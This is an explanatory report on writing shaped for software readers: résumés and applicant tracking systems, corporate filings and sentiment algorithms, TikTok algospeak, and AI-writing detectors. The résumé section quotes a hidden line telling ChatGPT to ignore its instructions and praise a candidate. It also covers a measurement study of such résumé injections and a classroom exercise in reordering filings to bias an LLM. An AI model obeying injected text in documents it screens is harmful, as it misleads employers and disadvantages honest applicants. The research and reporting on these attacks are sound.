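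No reliable figure exists for the share of applicants whom software rejects on its own. Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder, interviewed 25 American recruiters (Williams, 2025, *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*). Only two had switched on automatic rejection based on a résumé's content, and both were hiring large numbers of seasonal workers, according to Customer Service Manager's *The ATS Myth is Costing Your Contact Centre Talent*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure may include rejections based on knockout questions, which all 25 of Enhancv's recruiters used. Twenty-five interviews are also too few to establish what most employers do.

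Software can keep recruiters from seeing an application without formally rejecting it. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) points out that when hundreds of people apply, recruiters often look only at those the system ranks highest. College Recruiter (2026) argues that the software has in effect rejected the applicants recruiters never see.

The ICO largely agrees. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of them thought the software only supported their managers. In one example, the software marks candidates green, amber or red, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as automated, even though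 a person clicked the button.

Applications can go unread because of volume and timing as well as ranking. Some remote technical jobs attract more than 2,000 applications, according to Enhancv's recruiters (ClearanceJobs, 2026). More than half of the recruiters said that applying within two or three days of the posting greatly improved a candidate's chance of being seen. Spending a week perfecting keywords may therefore hurt an applicant's chances more than it helps.

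### From tailoring to hidden text

An essay is judged on the quality of its writing, so improving the writing improves what is being judged. Editing a résumé doesn't make the applicant better at the job, but it can give the employer a more accurate picture of the applicant. The fairest test of whether an adaptation is gaming is whether it makes that picture more accurate.

By that test, much tailoring is an improvement. In MPR News' *Turned down for a job?* (2013), a company representative told an applicant named Woodfield that a tracking system had disqualified him because his résumé lacked the phrase "HR Services". If he had done that kind of work, adding the phrase would have corrected the software's mistake and given a human reader accurate information. Putting employers' names before dates is also harmless.

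Copying a posting's wording can be honest if the applicant has the experience it describes, but an applicant can also paste in the whole list of requirements. CIO quoted advice from Preptel's chief executive that the systems gave the most weight to phrases that were rare in the company's other job ads. If he was right, applicants could work out from the posting which phrases to copy, whether or not those phrases were true of them.

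Chatbots have made it easier to tailor résumés to screening software. Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School told a reporter, in an article republished by Yeshiva University, that job seekers first responded to easy online applications by adding keywords. Stanton said they now use tools such as ChatGPT to describe their skills in each posting's own terms, which makes it harder for the software to tell applicants apart. AI screeners can favour AI-written résumés, but in a survey of 600 American hiring managers cited by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate for using one.

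A recruiter can doubt a visible claim or ask about it at an interview. Hidden text is meant to avoid that scrutiny. The applicant puts skills or phrases from the job posting where software will extract them but a person looking at the page won't see them. The recruiter then can't weigh or challenge those skills, whether they are real or invented.

Some applicants hide instructions for an LLM in their résumés rather than keywords. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a line in an engineer's résumé telling ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and describe the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). A hidden instruction works only if an LLM receives the text and follows it, whereas a hidden keyword can work on any system that matches words.

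### What 196,682 résumés contained

The best evidence on how often applicants hide text comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 real résumés supplied by hireEZ, a recruiting software company that also took part in the research. Of these, 83,277 came from a job-matching service and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

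Their detector first picked out text that a person probably couldn't see, then asked an LLM whether it looked like an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%. The rates in the two collections were similar, at 1.19% and 0.91%.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no commands to an AI. They hid lists of skills, descriptions of experience, certifications or requirements copied from a job posting. Commands made up 9.5% of cases in the matching service's résumés and 4.3% in the others. Together, these came to about 140 résumés, or one in every 1,400 that the researchers searched. General-purpose detectors, which mostly look for commands, did badly on this material. In a test, two of them caught no more than 7% of the résumés with hidden text, because a hidden list of programming languages reads like a visible one.

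Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but they also estimate that about one in seven of the flagged résumés was a false alarm, such as a leftover watermark, which would lower the figure. In a part of the data that they checked with a second detector, the first had missed at least 41 real cases, and the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. The larger uncertainty is about résumés that both detectors passed. The researchers inspected 100 of those and found no cases, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more missed cases than detected ones.

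The flagged résumés don't prove that 1% of applicants cheated. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, said some people may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

### Did the practice rise sevenfold?

The share of tracking-system résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching service, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. Yet Duke University's press release, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025".

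The two accounts probably use different measures. The press release's dates exactly match those of the matching service's data, for which Zhang and colleagues also estimated the monthly number of résumés with hidden text. They multiplied the share they found by the total number of résumés, and this estimate rose even as the share fell. For the number to rise sevenfold while the share fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, the total would have to grow about tenfold. A hiring service can grow that much by gaining customers, without applicants becoming any more likely to hide text.

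The sevenfold figure matters to people who handle those résumés, but it doesn't show that the tactic was becoming more popular. Kingery presents it as evidence that the rate had increased considerably, and calls the hidden text "hidden instructions", a term that fits fewer than one in ten cases. The paper's abstract is also imprecise in saying that the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, since the share in the tracking-system data had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2025.

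Job seekers were hiding keywords in their résumés in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. IT World Canada's *Recruiting software* describes job seekers learning to game the first keyword-matching systems, and by 2004 about 90% of the top 500 American employers used recruiting software.

### Why surveys give much higher figures

In a survey the hiring platform Greenhouse published in November 2025, 41% of 1,200 American job seekers said they had hidden text in an application to get past AI filters. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that 52% of the rest were considering it. But the company had told the New York Times that only 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of that year contained hidden messages. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, according to Entrepreneur.

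| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text, 2019–2025 | 1% |
| Greenhouse's platform | Résumés with hidden text, early 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | Hiring managers who have caught hidden prompts | 22% |
| Greenhouse survey | Job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

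The survey counts people who have ever hidden text in a résumé, while the platforms count résumés that contain hidden text. Someone who tried it once and then sent fifty ordinary résumés is one of the 41% but adds only one résumé to the platforms' counts. This difference can't explain the whole gap. For 41% of applicants to produce a rate of 1%, each would have to hide text in only about one application in 40, but people tend to reuse a résumé once they have made it.

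Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. "Prompt injection" is a technical term, and someone who had asked ChatGPT to add keywords might have said yes. Other answers in the survey could be just as broad. The 36% who said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview might include people who only blurred an untidy room. An earlier Greenhouse survey of 2,200 job seekers, covered in UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* (2025), found that 28% used AI to generate fake work samples and 47% embellished their qualifications. A detector that looks for hidden text would miss both tactics.

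The hiring managers' 22% fits the low rate well. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who receives 100 résumés has a 63% chance of getting at least one with hidden text. ManpowerGroup's 10% is harder to explain, but it may include accidental hidden text that Zhang and colleagues' detector dismissed, or its applicants may differ from hireEZ's.

### Does hidden text help?

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the tactic worked. They had no record of who got an interview, and they chose not to experiment on live hiring systems because that could have harmed applicants. Neil Gong, a co-author, says in the press release that such attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years ago, but the study did not measure this.

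The other evidence is anecdotal. Rumage repeats the story of a recent graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from 30 after hiding an instruction in her résumé. Luck alone would rarely produce such a difference, but she may have changed other things about her applications, and people for whom the trick failed are less likely to tell a newspaper about it.

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, said in an interview that hidden keywords work, but might account for only 10% or 15% of the variation between accepted and rejected résumés. *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him but gives no data to support this.

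Most recruiters in Rumage's article say that hidden text doesn't work. The recruiter Mike Peditto says very few companies simply send résumés to ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good. Many systems also strip out a résumé's formatting and show recruiters the extracted text, including the hidden words. Peditto says the recruiters he has talked to almost always reject candidates who hide text. But recruiters can only reject the ones they notice, so they can't tell how often the tactic succeeds.

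### What applicants and recruiters think is fair

Fortune (2025) reported that some applicants see AI as a way of "leveling the playing field" against employers who use it to filter them. Only 8% of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey thought AI made hiring fairer. Recruiters have doubts too, with only 21% very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. The British public seems more relaxed. People surveyed for the ICO were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs, though warier of personality assessments.

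Recruiters disagree about applicants who try to trick résumé-scanning software. *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It* (Gorelick, 2025), in the New York Times, quotes one recruiter as saying "Some managers think it's a stroke of genius" and reports that others call it deceitful. *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (MATR, 2026), written by a recruiter, doesn't blame the candidates, because employers have built systems that "reward people who know how to talk to machines".

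That is a fair complaint about employers, but it doesn't justify hidden text. A false keyword that moves one applicant up a ranked list moves others down, and it most directly harms honest applicants who face the same software. Woodfield had a legitimate grievance that a visible phrase would have resolved.

Applicants in the UK can also challenge a decision that software makes without a real person involved and ask for human review, according to the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Employers must tell them that the decision is automated. But many of the employers the ICO spoke to didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they hadn't told applicants.

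## Company reports written for trading algorithms

Public companies, like job applicants, write the same text for software and people, but their writing is much better documented. Companies whose shares trade in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, which puts them online. For years the SEC also released logs of who downloaded them. Researchers can therefore track changes in a company's wording and estimate how many programs were collecting its reports.

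A change in wording still doesn't show that companies were writing for programs. Reports may contain fewer negative words because business improved or because corporate prose became more cheerful everywhere. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, therefore used the 2011 publication of a new list of negative words, which changed the words that software treated as bad without changing how business was going.

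### Scoring a report by counting words

Investment funds use software to read company reports partly because there is so much text. Annual reports became five times as long between 2005 and 2017, according to research that Cao and colleagues cite. Funds also use software for speed, since a fund that trades within seconds can act before an analyst has finished the first page. Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade on mathematical models, downloaded more reports by machine than any other large investors the researchers could identify.

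A simple sentiment program calculates what share of a report's words appear on a list of negative words. Researchers long used a general list from Harvard, which came from psychology and sociology. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested that list on 50,115 annual reports. Almost three-quarters of the words the list counted as negative aren't usually bad news in finance, such as "tax", "board" and "liability".

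"When Is a Liability Not a Liability?" lists 2,337 words that usually signal bad news in company reports, including "felony" and "misstatement". Reports with a larger share of these words tended to coincide with worse stock returns in the first few days after filing. The share of words counted as negative by the Harvard dictionary, a general-purpose word list, showed no such pattern.

Here is a made-up example of 20 words: "The board approved the closure of our plant in Ohio. Sales declined in March in our two largest foreign markets." A program using the Harvard list counts "board" and "foreign". With the finance list, it counts "closure" and "declined". Both scores are 2 in 20, or 10%, but only the words on the finance list convey the bad news. If the company writes "fell" instead of "declined", the finance score drops to 5%, though a human reader learns the same thing. Scores for real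 reports are much lower, averaging 1.6% on the finance list and 4.0% on the Harvard list.

### Measuring the machine audience

Cao and colleagues treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day. They also counted programs that the SEC's logs identified as web crawlers. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

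For each new report, the researchers estimated the machine audience from downloads of the company's reports over the previous four quarters, so the new report's wording couldn't have affected the estimate. But downloads are only a proxy for machine reading, since a program can save a file that nobody analyses.

Trading data suggest that at least some of the programs that downloaded reports used them to trade. The first profitable trade after a report's release came 13 to 22 seconds sooner when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher.

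Companies with larger machine audiences also made their reports easier for software to process, by 0.24 standard deviations in the researchers' preferred comparison. The number of downloads by people was not linked to how easily software could process a report. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives the example of tagging a table so that a program can recognise it. This kind of change is hard to object to, because the figures stay the same and more investors can use them.

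### Before and after the list

In their main test, Cao and colleagues compared reports from 2004 to 2010 with reports from 2012 to 2016 to see whether companies with more machine readers cut their use of the listed words by more than other companies did. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all companies equally, such as a recovering economy or a fashion for upbeat prose.

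After 2011, a machine audience one standard deviation larger was associated with an additional drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the finance-list score. That is about one fewer listed word per thousand, compared with an average of 16 per thousand. The Harvard score didn't fall, and in one version of the test it rose slightly, so some writers may have replaced words on the finance list with synonyms on the older Harvard list.

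The timing also points to the list as a cause. The use of negative words followed similar trends in the third of reports with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest until the list appeared, then diverged. If companies with heavily downloaded reports had already been dropping negative words faster, the list would be a much less convincing cause.

Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words that suggest lawsuits ("claimant"), uncertainty ("contingency"), and too little or too much confidence ("possibly", "must"). Companies with larger machine audiences cut back on all of these after 2011.

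These effects are smaller than they may sound, because one standard deviation means nearly six times as many machine downloads. Much of the variation in downloads comes from growth over the years. In the researchers' analysis, the year and company characteristics such as size account for about 92% of the variation, and what remains has a standard deviation only about 0.28 times as large. A company whose machine downloads exceeded those of similar companies in the same year by one of these smaller standard deviations would have used roughly three fewer listed words in every 10,000.

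### Could something else explain it?

Machine downloads are higher for large companies and for those whose shares trade heavily. These companies can also afford advisers who keep up with finance research. Cao and colleagues adjusted for size, trading volume, profitability and other characteristics, but their main equation assumes that these characteristics had the same effect on wording before and after 2011. If large companies became more careful about their language after 2011 for reasons unrelated to machines, the estimated effect of machine downloads could include part of that change.

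Machine downloads reflect more than a company's fame. In 2016, Campbell Soup and Tyson Foods were among the companies with the most machine downloads, according to slides by Cao and colleagues. Apple and Alphabet were among those with the smallest share of downloads by machine, presumably because so many people look them up.

A drop in bad news is harder to rule out as a reason for the change in wording. "Restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring" were among the words that declined most after 2011. Each names an event as well as setting a tone, and a company with no accounts to restate has little reason to use the word "restatement".

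A company with less bad news should use fewer negative words from both lists, but the Harvard list is a weak check because Loughran and McDonald showed that most of the words it picks up have little to do with bad news. More uses of words like "tax" or "board" could hide a fall in the words that do. The researchers also adjusted for misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the result barely changed. Those events are rare, though, and most bad news is milder, such as a weak quarter or a lost customer.

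A draft of Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, so some companies could have reacted before 2011. That would probably make the later change look smaller than it was.

Differences between companies support the idea that managers chose their words deliberately. The drop was smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where a misleadingly positive report can be expensive. It was somewhat larger among companies about to raise money, although that difference could more easily be due to chance.

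Together, these findings are good evidence that machine readers led companies to change some of their wording. The evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of old and new reports, because any other explanation would have to account for the timing, the companies affected and the particular words they dropped. But nobody assigned machine readers to companies at random, so it is weaker than the experiments in which researchers told randomly chosen people that an AI would judge them.

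### A language model and a microphone

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for word order and context. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial text to classify sentences in the section of the annual report where managers discuss results. Between 2016–2017 and 2019, companies whose investors had more AI capability made larger cuts to their share of negative sentences.

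The SEC's download logs stopped in 2017, so this test used other measures of the audience. One was the share of a company's stock held by investors that had advertised AI jobs. Another was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where its investors were headquartered. A company has little control over where its investors are based, so the second measure helps separate cause from coincidence.

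But this test has only one year of data after BERT appeared. BERT also has no published list of words to avoid, so a company would have had to run drafts through a model to learn what it marked as negative. Since BERT classifies whole sentences, replacing "declined" with "fell" might not help much. A drop in negative sentences could mean that managers framed events differently, left some out, or had less bad news.

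Investors can also analyse how executives sound. The researchers used software to rate the voices in 43,462 conference calls between 2010 and 2016. Executives sounded more positive and slightly more excited when their company had a larger machine audience. Each standard deviation increase in downloads went with a 0.28 standard deviation increase in how positive they sounded. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts.

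This evidence is weaker than the word-list result because there is no event that allows a before-and-after comparison. It also depends on the assumption that investors who downloaded a company's reports by machine were analysing its calls too. However, at least one executive has described adapting his speech. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

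### Did investors lose information?

Replacing "declined" with "fell" is a way of gaming the algorithm, but it does little harm to a person who reads the sentence. A fund that relies on counts of negative words will view the company more favorably than it should.

Leaving out the fall in sales would hurt everyone, but counting words doesn't show whether a company omitted a fact or replaced a word. Cao and colleagues found that the finance-list score predicted stock returns less well after 2011, as we would expect if companies had learned to manage the score. But trading signals often weaken after publication anyway, because more investors use them.

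Machine reading may have put slower investors at a disadvantage even where companies hid nothing. After a filing, the gap between a share's buying and selling prices widened more when machine downloads were high. An increase of one standard deviation in downloads was associated with extra widening of about 3% of the average gap. The researchers interpret this as a sign that traders with software understood the news before others did.

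A more recent paper, *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, looked at what companies chose to reveal after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It found that companies whose disclosures were processed more by AI cut back on voluntary disclosure. The proposed explanation is that AI errors make silence less suspicious, because an investor who finds nothing about a subject can't be sure whether the company withheld it or the AI missed it. Investors would also trust what the AI reports a little less, so companies would gain less by volunteering information. Processing became faster, but the study found no evidence of a net gain in information quality.

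### When AI writes the reports

Companies now use AI to write disclosures, and they expect investors to use AI to read them. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention When AI Writes for AI* cites research that attributes up to 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024 to generative AI. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff said they used AI in their work.

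*More Than Human*, the largest study cited here on whether AI drafting makes it easier to mislead investors, found no sign that it does. It used LLMs to detect AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. This language was more positive and more sophisticated, but managers with stronger incentives to distort the market's view tended to use less of it. Greater use of AI language was also associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. These benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone.

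The study also used instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside influence on AI use to separate cause from correlation, and concluded that AI had made the calls more informative. This holds only if the outside influence didn't affect the calls in any other way. A detector may also mistake polished human speech for AI text, and well-prepared companies may be both more polished and more informative. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a more positive tone as proof of deception.

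Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University studied 108 management discussions by 27 large American companies between 2021 and 2024. The D&O Diary reports that the tone became more positive even when results got worse, and that the most positive reports often came from the worst performers. Bar-Hava thinks companies were trying to influence algorithms. But her sample is small, and The D&O Diary describes no comparison with companies that had fewer machine readers. Struggling companies also had reasons to sound positive long before investors used software.

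Some advice for companies is harmless. The lawyer Broc Romanek, in *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, recommends clean web formatting, consistent data tags and earnings calls that stay "human and honest". *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, from the Austrian university USTP, found that annual reports published as web pages were three times as likely to appear in chatbot answers as reports in other formats. The format may not be the cause, since companies that publish web versions may differ in other ways. Still, an investor is better off if the chatbot uses the company's own report.

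Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practise a version of this by reordering a report's paragraphs, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from an LLM. Other students then try to undo the bias. Reordering can work because some models are less likely to use material in the middle of a long document.

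A word count wouldn't detect this tactic, since the reordered report contains the same words. Levy thinks the SEC should pay more attention to how managers might bias what AI tools find. The agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering shorter disclosures on executive pay and business risks. That would leave fewer pages to hide something in, but it would also give less information to investors who now have software to search it.

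## Writing to avoid being flagged

People who post about suicide prevention on TikTok, and students whose universities run essays through AI detectors, mostly want the software not to react to their writing at all. Job applicants, by contrast, want software to rank their résumés highly, and companies want it to score their reports as good news.

It is hard to learn how to avoid being flagged, because a writer who isn't flagged can't tell whether the precaution was needed. A video that uses "unalive" and stays up might also have stayed up with "kill". A writer who never tries the ordinary word won't find out, and may keep following a rule that doesn't exist.

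### Code words on TikTok

Algospeak is the set of code words, misspellings and emojis that people use on social media because they think software will remove or demote the ordinary word. "Seggs" means sex, and "unalive" can mean kill, dead or suicide. Yates (2024) reports in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* that the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship".

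In the summer of 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who had used algospeak, including sex educators, comedians and people who posted about race or gay life. Many had learned it by trial and error, and some copied other creators. Most had concluded that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, regardless of context. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because its text included the word "harassment".

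The creators said they had fewer problems once they used algospeak, and one put its success rate at 90%. But they hadn't posted matching videos with and without the code words, so they couldn't know what would have happened otherwise. The researchers also found the creators by searching for algospeak, so they missed anyone who had tried it and given up, or who covered the same subjects in plain words without trouble.

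*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) concluded that algospeak helped creators avoid penalties but often made it harder for them to make good content. After TikTok took down several of his videos, the comedian Alex Pearlman started calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man", but he told the BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that much of the audience won't know who he means.

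### Real rules and rumours

YouTube, Meta and TikTok all told the BBC that they don't keep lists of forbidden words, but at least one such list has existed. DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* reports that German journalists found TikTok blocking particular words, including "Auschwitz" and terms used by gay and transgender people. TikTok's word filter also blocked the name of the tennis player Peng Shuai, the kind of mistake creators complain about. TikTok said this happened automatically because the name contains the letters "hua", an insult in Austria.

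Platforms have also suppressed whole subjects or groups of people. The BBC reports that leaked documents from 2019 showed TikTok telling moderators to hold back posts by users who were poor, disabled or "ugly", and that Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. Platforms still remove some posts by mistake. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that in 2026 TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated systems had flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour", and the company rejected an appeal.

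People adopt other code words because of a rumour alone. In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles, by which they meant a wave of protests against immigration raids. They thought platforms were hiding news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote the 2025 book *Algospeak*, found no evidence of this. He told viewers that people were "hypercorrecting" because they weren't sure what the software would censor. The coded videos then became more popular than ordinary ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, and this popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

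"Unalive" probably belongs somewhere in between. The BBC asks why TikTok hasn't suppressed the word if it wants to limit videos about murder. TikTok can block substitutes. When the researchers who interviewed the 19 creators searched the app for 70 algospeak terms, three returned only reminders of the rules or helpline numbers. TikTok's tolerance of "unalive" therefore suggests that it isn't trying to suppress the subject. Its software could still wrongly flag a harmless video that says "kill", which would give creators some reason to keep using the substitute.

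Creators are right that the software makes mistakes and that some word filters have existed, but they have much less evidence about which words get flagged today.

### From captions to conversation

Some people now use algospeak where no software is involved. In *Dodging the algorithm*, published in The DePaulia, a student admits to using it without noticing and says that "unalive" has moved into everyday conversation. The student also writes that many users have censored themselves more carefully since American investors took control of TikTok in January 2026. This is one student's impression, so it can't show how common algospeak is in conversation, but it does show that people can keep using these words when there is no algorithm to avoid.

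Journalists also deliberately change their wording to avoid being flagged. Erika Marzano, who works on audience development at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team alters the spelling of sensitive words, which viewers can usually still recognise, but avoids euphemisms because they may make sense only to one group or in one language.

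### Warning writers about a detector

An AI detector uses differences in style to estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Its users include universities, employers and editors.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested the effect of warning people that a program would look for AI writing in their text. In the experiments on announced AI graders, the program was said to judge quality instead. Tabach gave 21 people the same chatbot and asked each to write two opinion pieces, one for remote work and one against. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and the other nine saw no notice.

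The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, but their finished texts were much like the other group's. Most people in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's replies almost word for word, and the groups barely differed in vocabulary, sentence length or use of "I" and "we".

Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers had access to a chatbot. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time.

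This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Tabach's significance test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent when they involve only 41 texts by 21 people. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned group's share falls to 52.11%, and the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the warning may be why that person avoided the chatbot, in which case leaving the pieces out removes part of the effect. Tabach also assigned people to the groups alternately, not at random, and nobody faced a penalty for being caught.

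The experiment suggests that a warning makes people work a little harder on text that a chatbot mostly wrote. It can't show what a warning does to people who write everything themselves.

### The decline of "delve"

Scientists seem to have reacted when several papers in March and April 2024 named words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted online between 2018 and 2024. The use of "delve" and "intricate" had been climbing but began to fall in April 2024. The use of "significant" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had linked it to ChatGPT that same month.

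Geng and Trotta think authors dropped the words that had become suspect. "Significant" is so common in science that it raises little suspicion, and fewer people had heard the warning about it. Their earlier paper, which gave that warning, had 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for two papers that had named "intricate".

Another research team attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline had already begun, and that a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts. This is a good argument that GPT-4o did not start the decline, but a weaker one that it did not contribute later. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found that words typical of AI also peaked around 2024 and then became less common in papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Their data run to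 2026, by which time researchers had newer models that may have used "delve" less often.

Word counts also don't show whether an author removed a word from a chatbot's draft or from her own. If "delve" became rarer than it was before ChatGPT, that would suggest that authors who write their own drafts were avoiding it too. People can also pick up such words from chatbots and use them unaided. Kosch and colleagues describe research that found the same words became more common in unscripted academic podcasts after ChatGPT's release.

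Either way, publishing the list made it less useful, as happened with Loughran and McDonald's list of negative words once companies knew about it. Readers can now tell little about who wrote a paper from the absence of "delve", and they may hold the word against someone who has always liked it.

There is less evidence about how many honest writers change their prose. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers who say they were falsely accused wonder what triggered the flag. Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. Both reports show that people are worried, but neither measures how much they change their writing or whether it gets worse.

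### How often detectors are wrong about human writing

The best way to measure false alarms is to test a detector on text from before ChatGPT. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) did this in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, using applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant submitted about five essays. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates across the 2020, 2021 and 2022 admissions cycles for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed".

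| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

A cautious reader of the scores would therefore wrongly accuse very few people, while one who treated "mixed" as proof of cheating could wrongly accuse more than one applicant in ten. The rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay because each essay adds another chance of a mistake. A student who submits dozens of essays during a degree faces an even greater risk.

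Detector results also depend on how the essays are prepared. Isley and colleagues removed formatting, headers and essay questions before they ran the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all years, 865 of them from AI to another label. A university that uploads essays without removing this material might get more false alarms than the table suggests.

Other tests of the same two detectors also found that errors on older human writing are rare. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The low error rate doesn't extend to every detector. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

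### Who gets flagged

The common belief that AI detectors discriminate against non-native speakers of English was well founded in 2023. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native writers, and on average the detectors called 61% of the essays AI-generated. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) repeats that figure as evidence that detectors fail today, but the figure describes products that are now three years out of date.

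Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. GPTZero made so few mistakes that the study could have missed a modest difference, though not an error rate near 61%. People applying to a competitive programme may also write more fluent English than most learners.

People who write their own text and ask AI to polish it now run a much larger risk of being flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model rewrote those abstracts to improve the prose, GPTZero flagged 38% of them and Pangram flagged 64%. When abstracts from 2023 to 2025 were rewritten, GPTZero flagged 49% and Pangram flagged 80%.

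Karr and colleagues describe this as punishing honest editing. That is only partly fair, because they told the model to rewrite the prose, not just correct the grammar, and some universities forbid such rewriting. The detectors correctly detected AI's influence on the wording, but they can't determine whose ideas the text contains, so a student who had AI improve her own argument may get the same label as one who had AI invent one.

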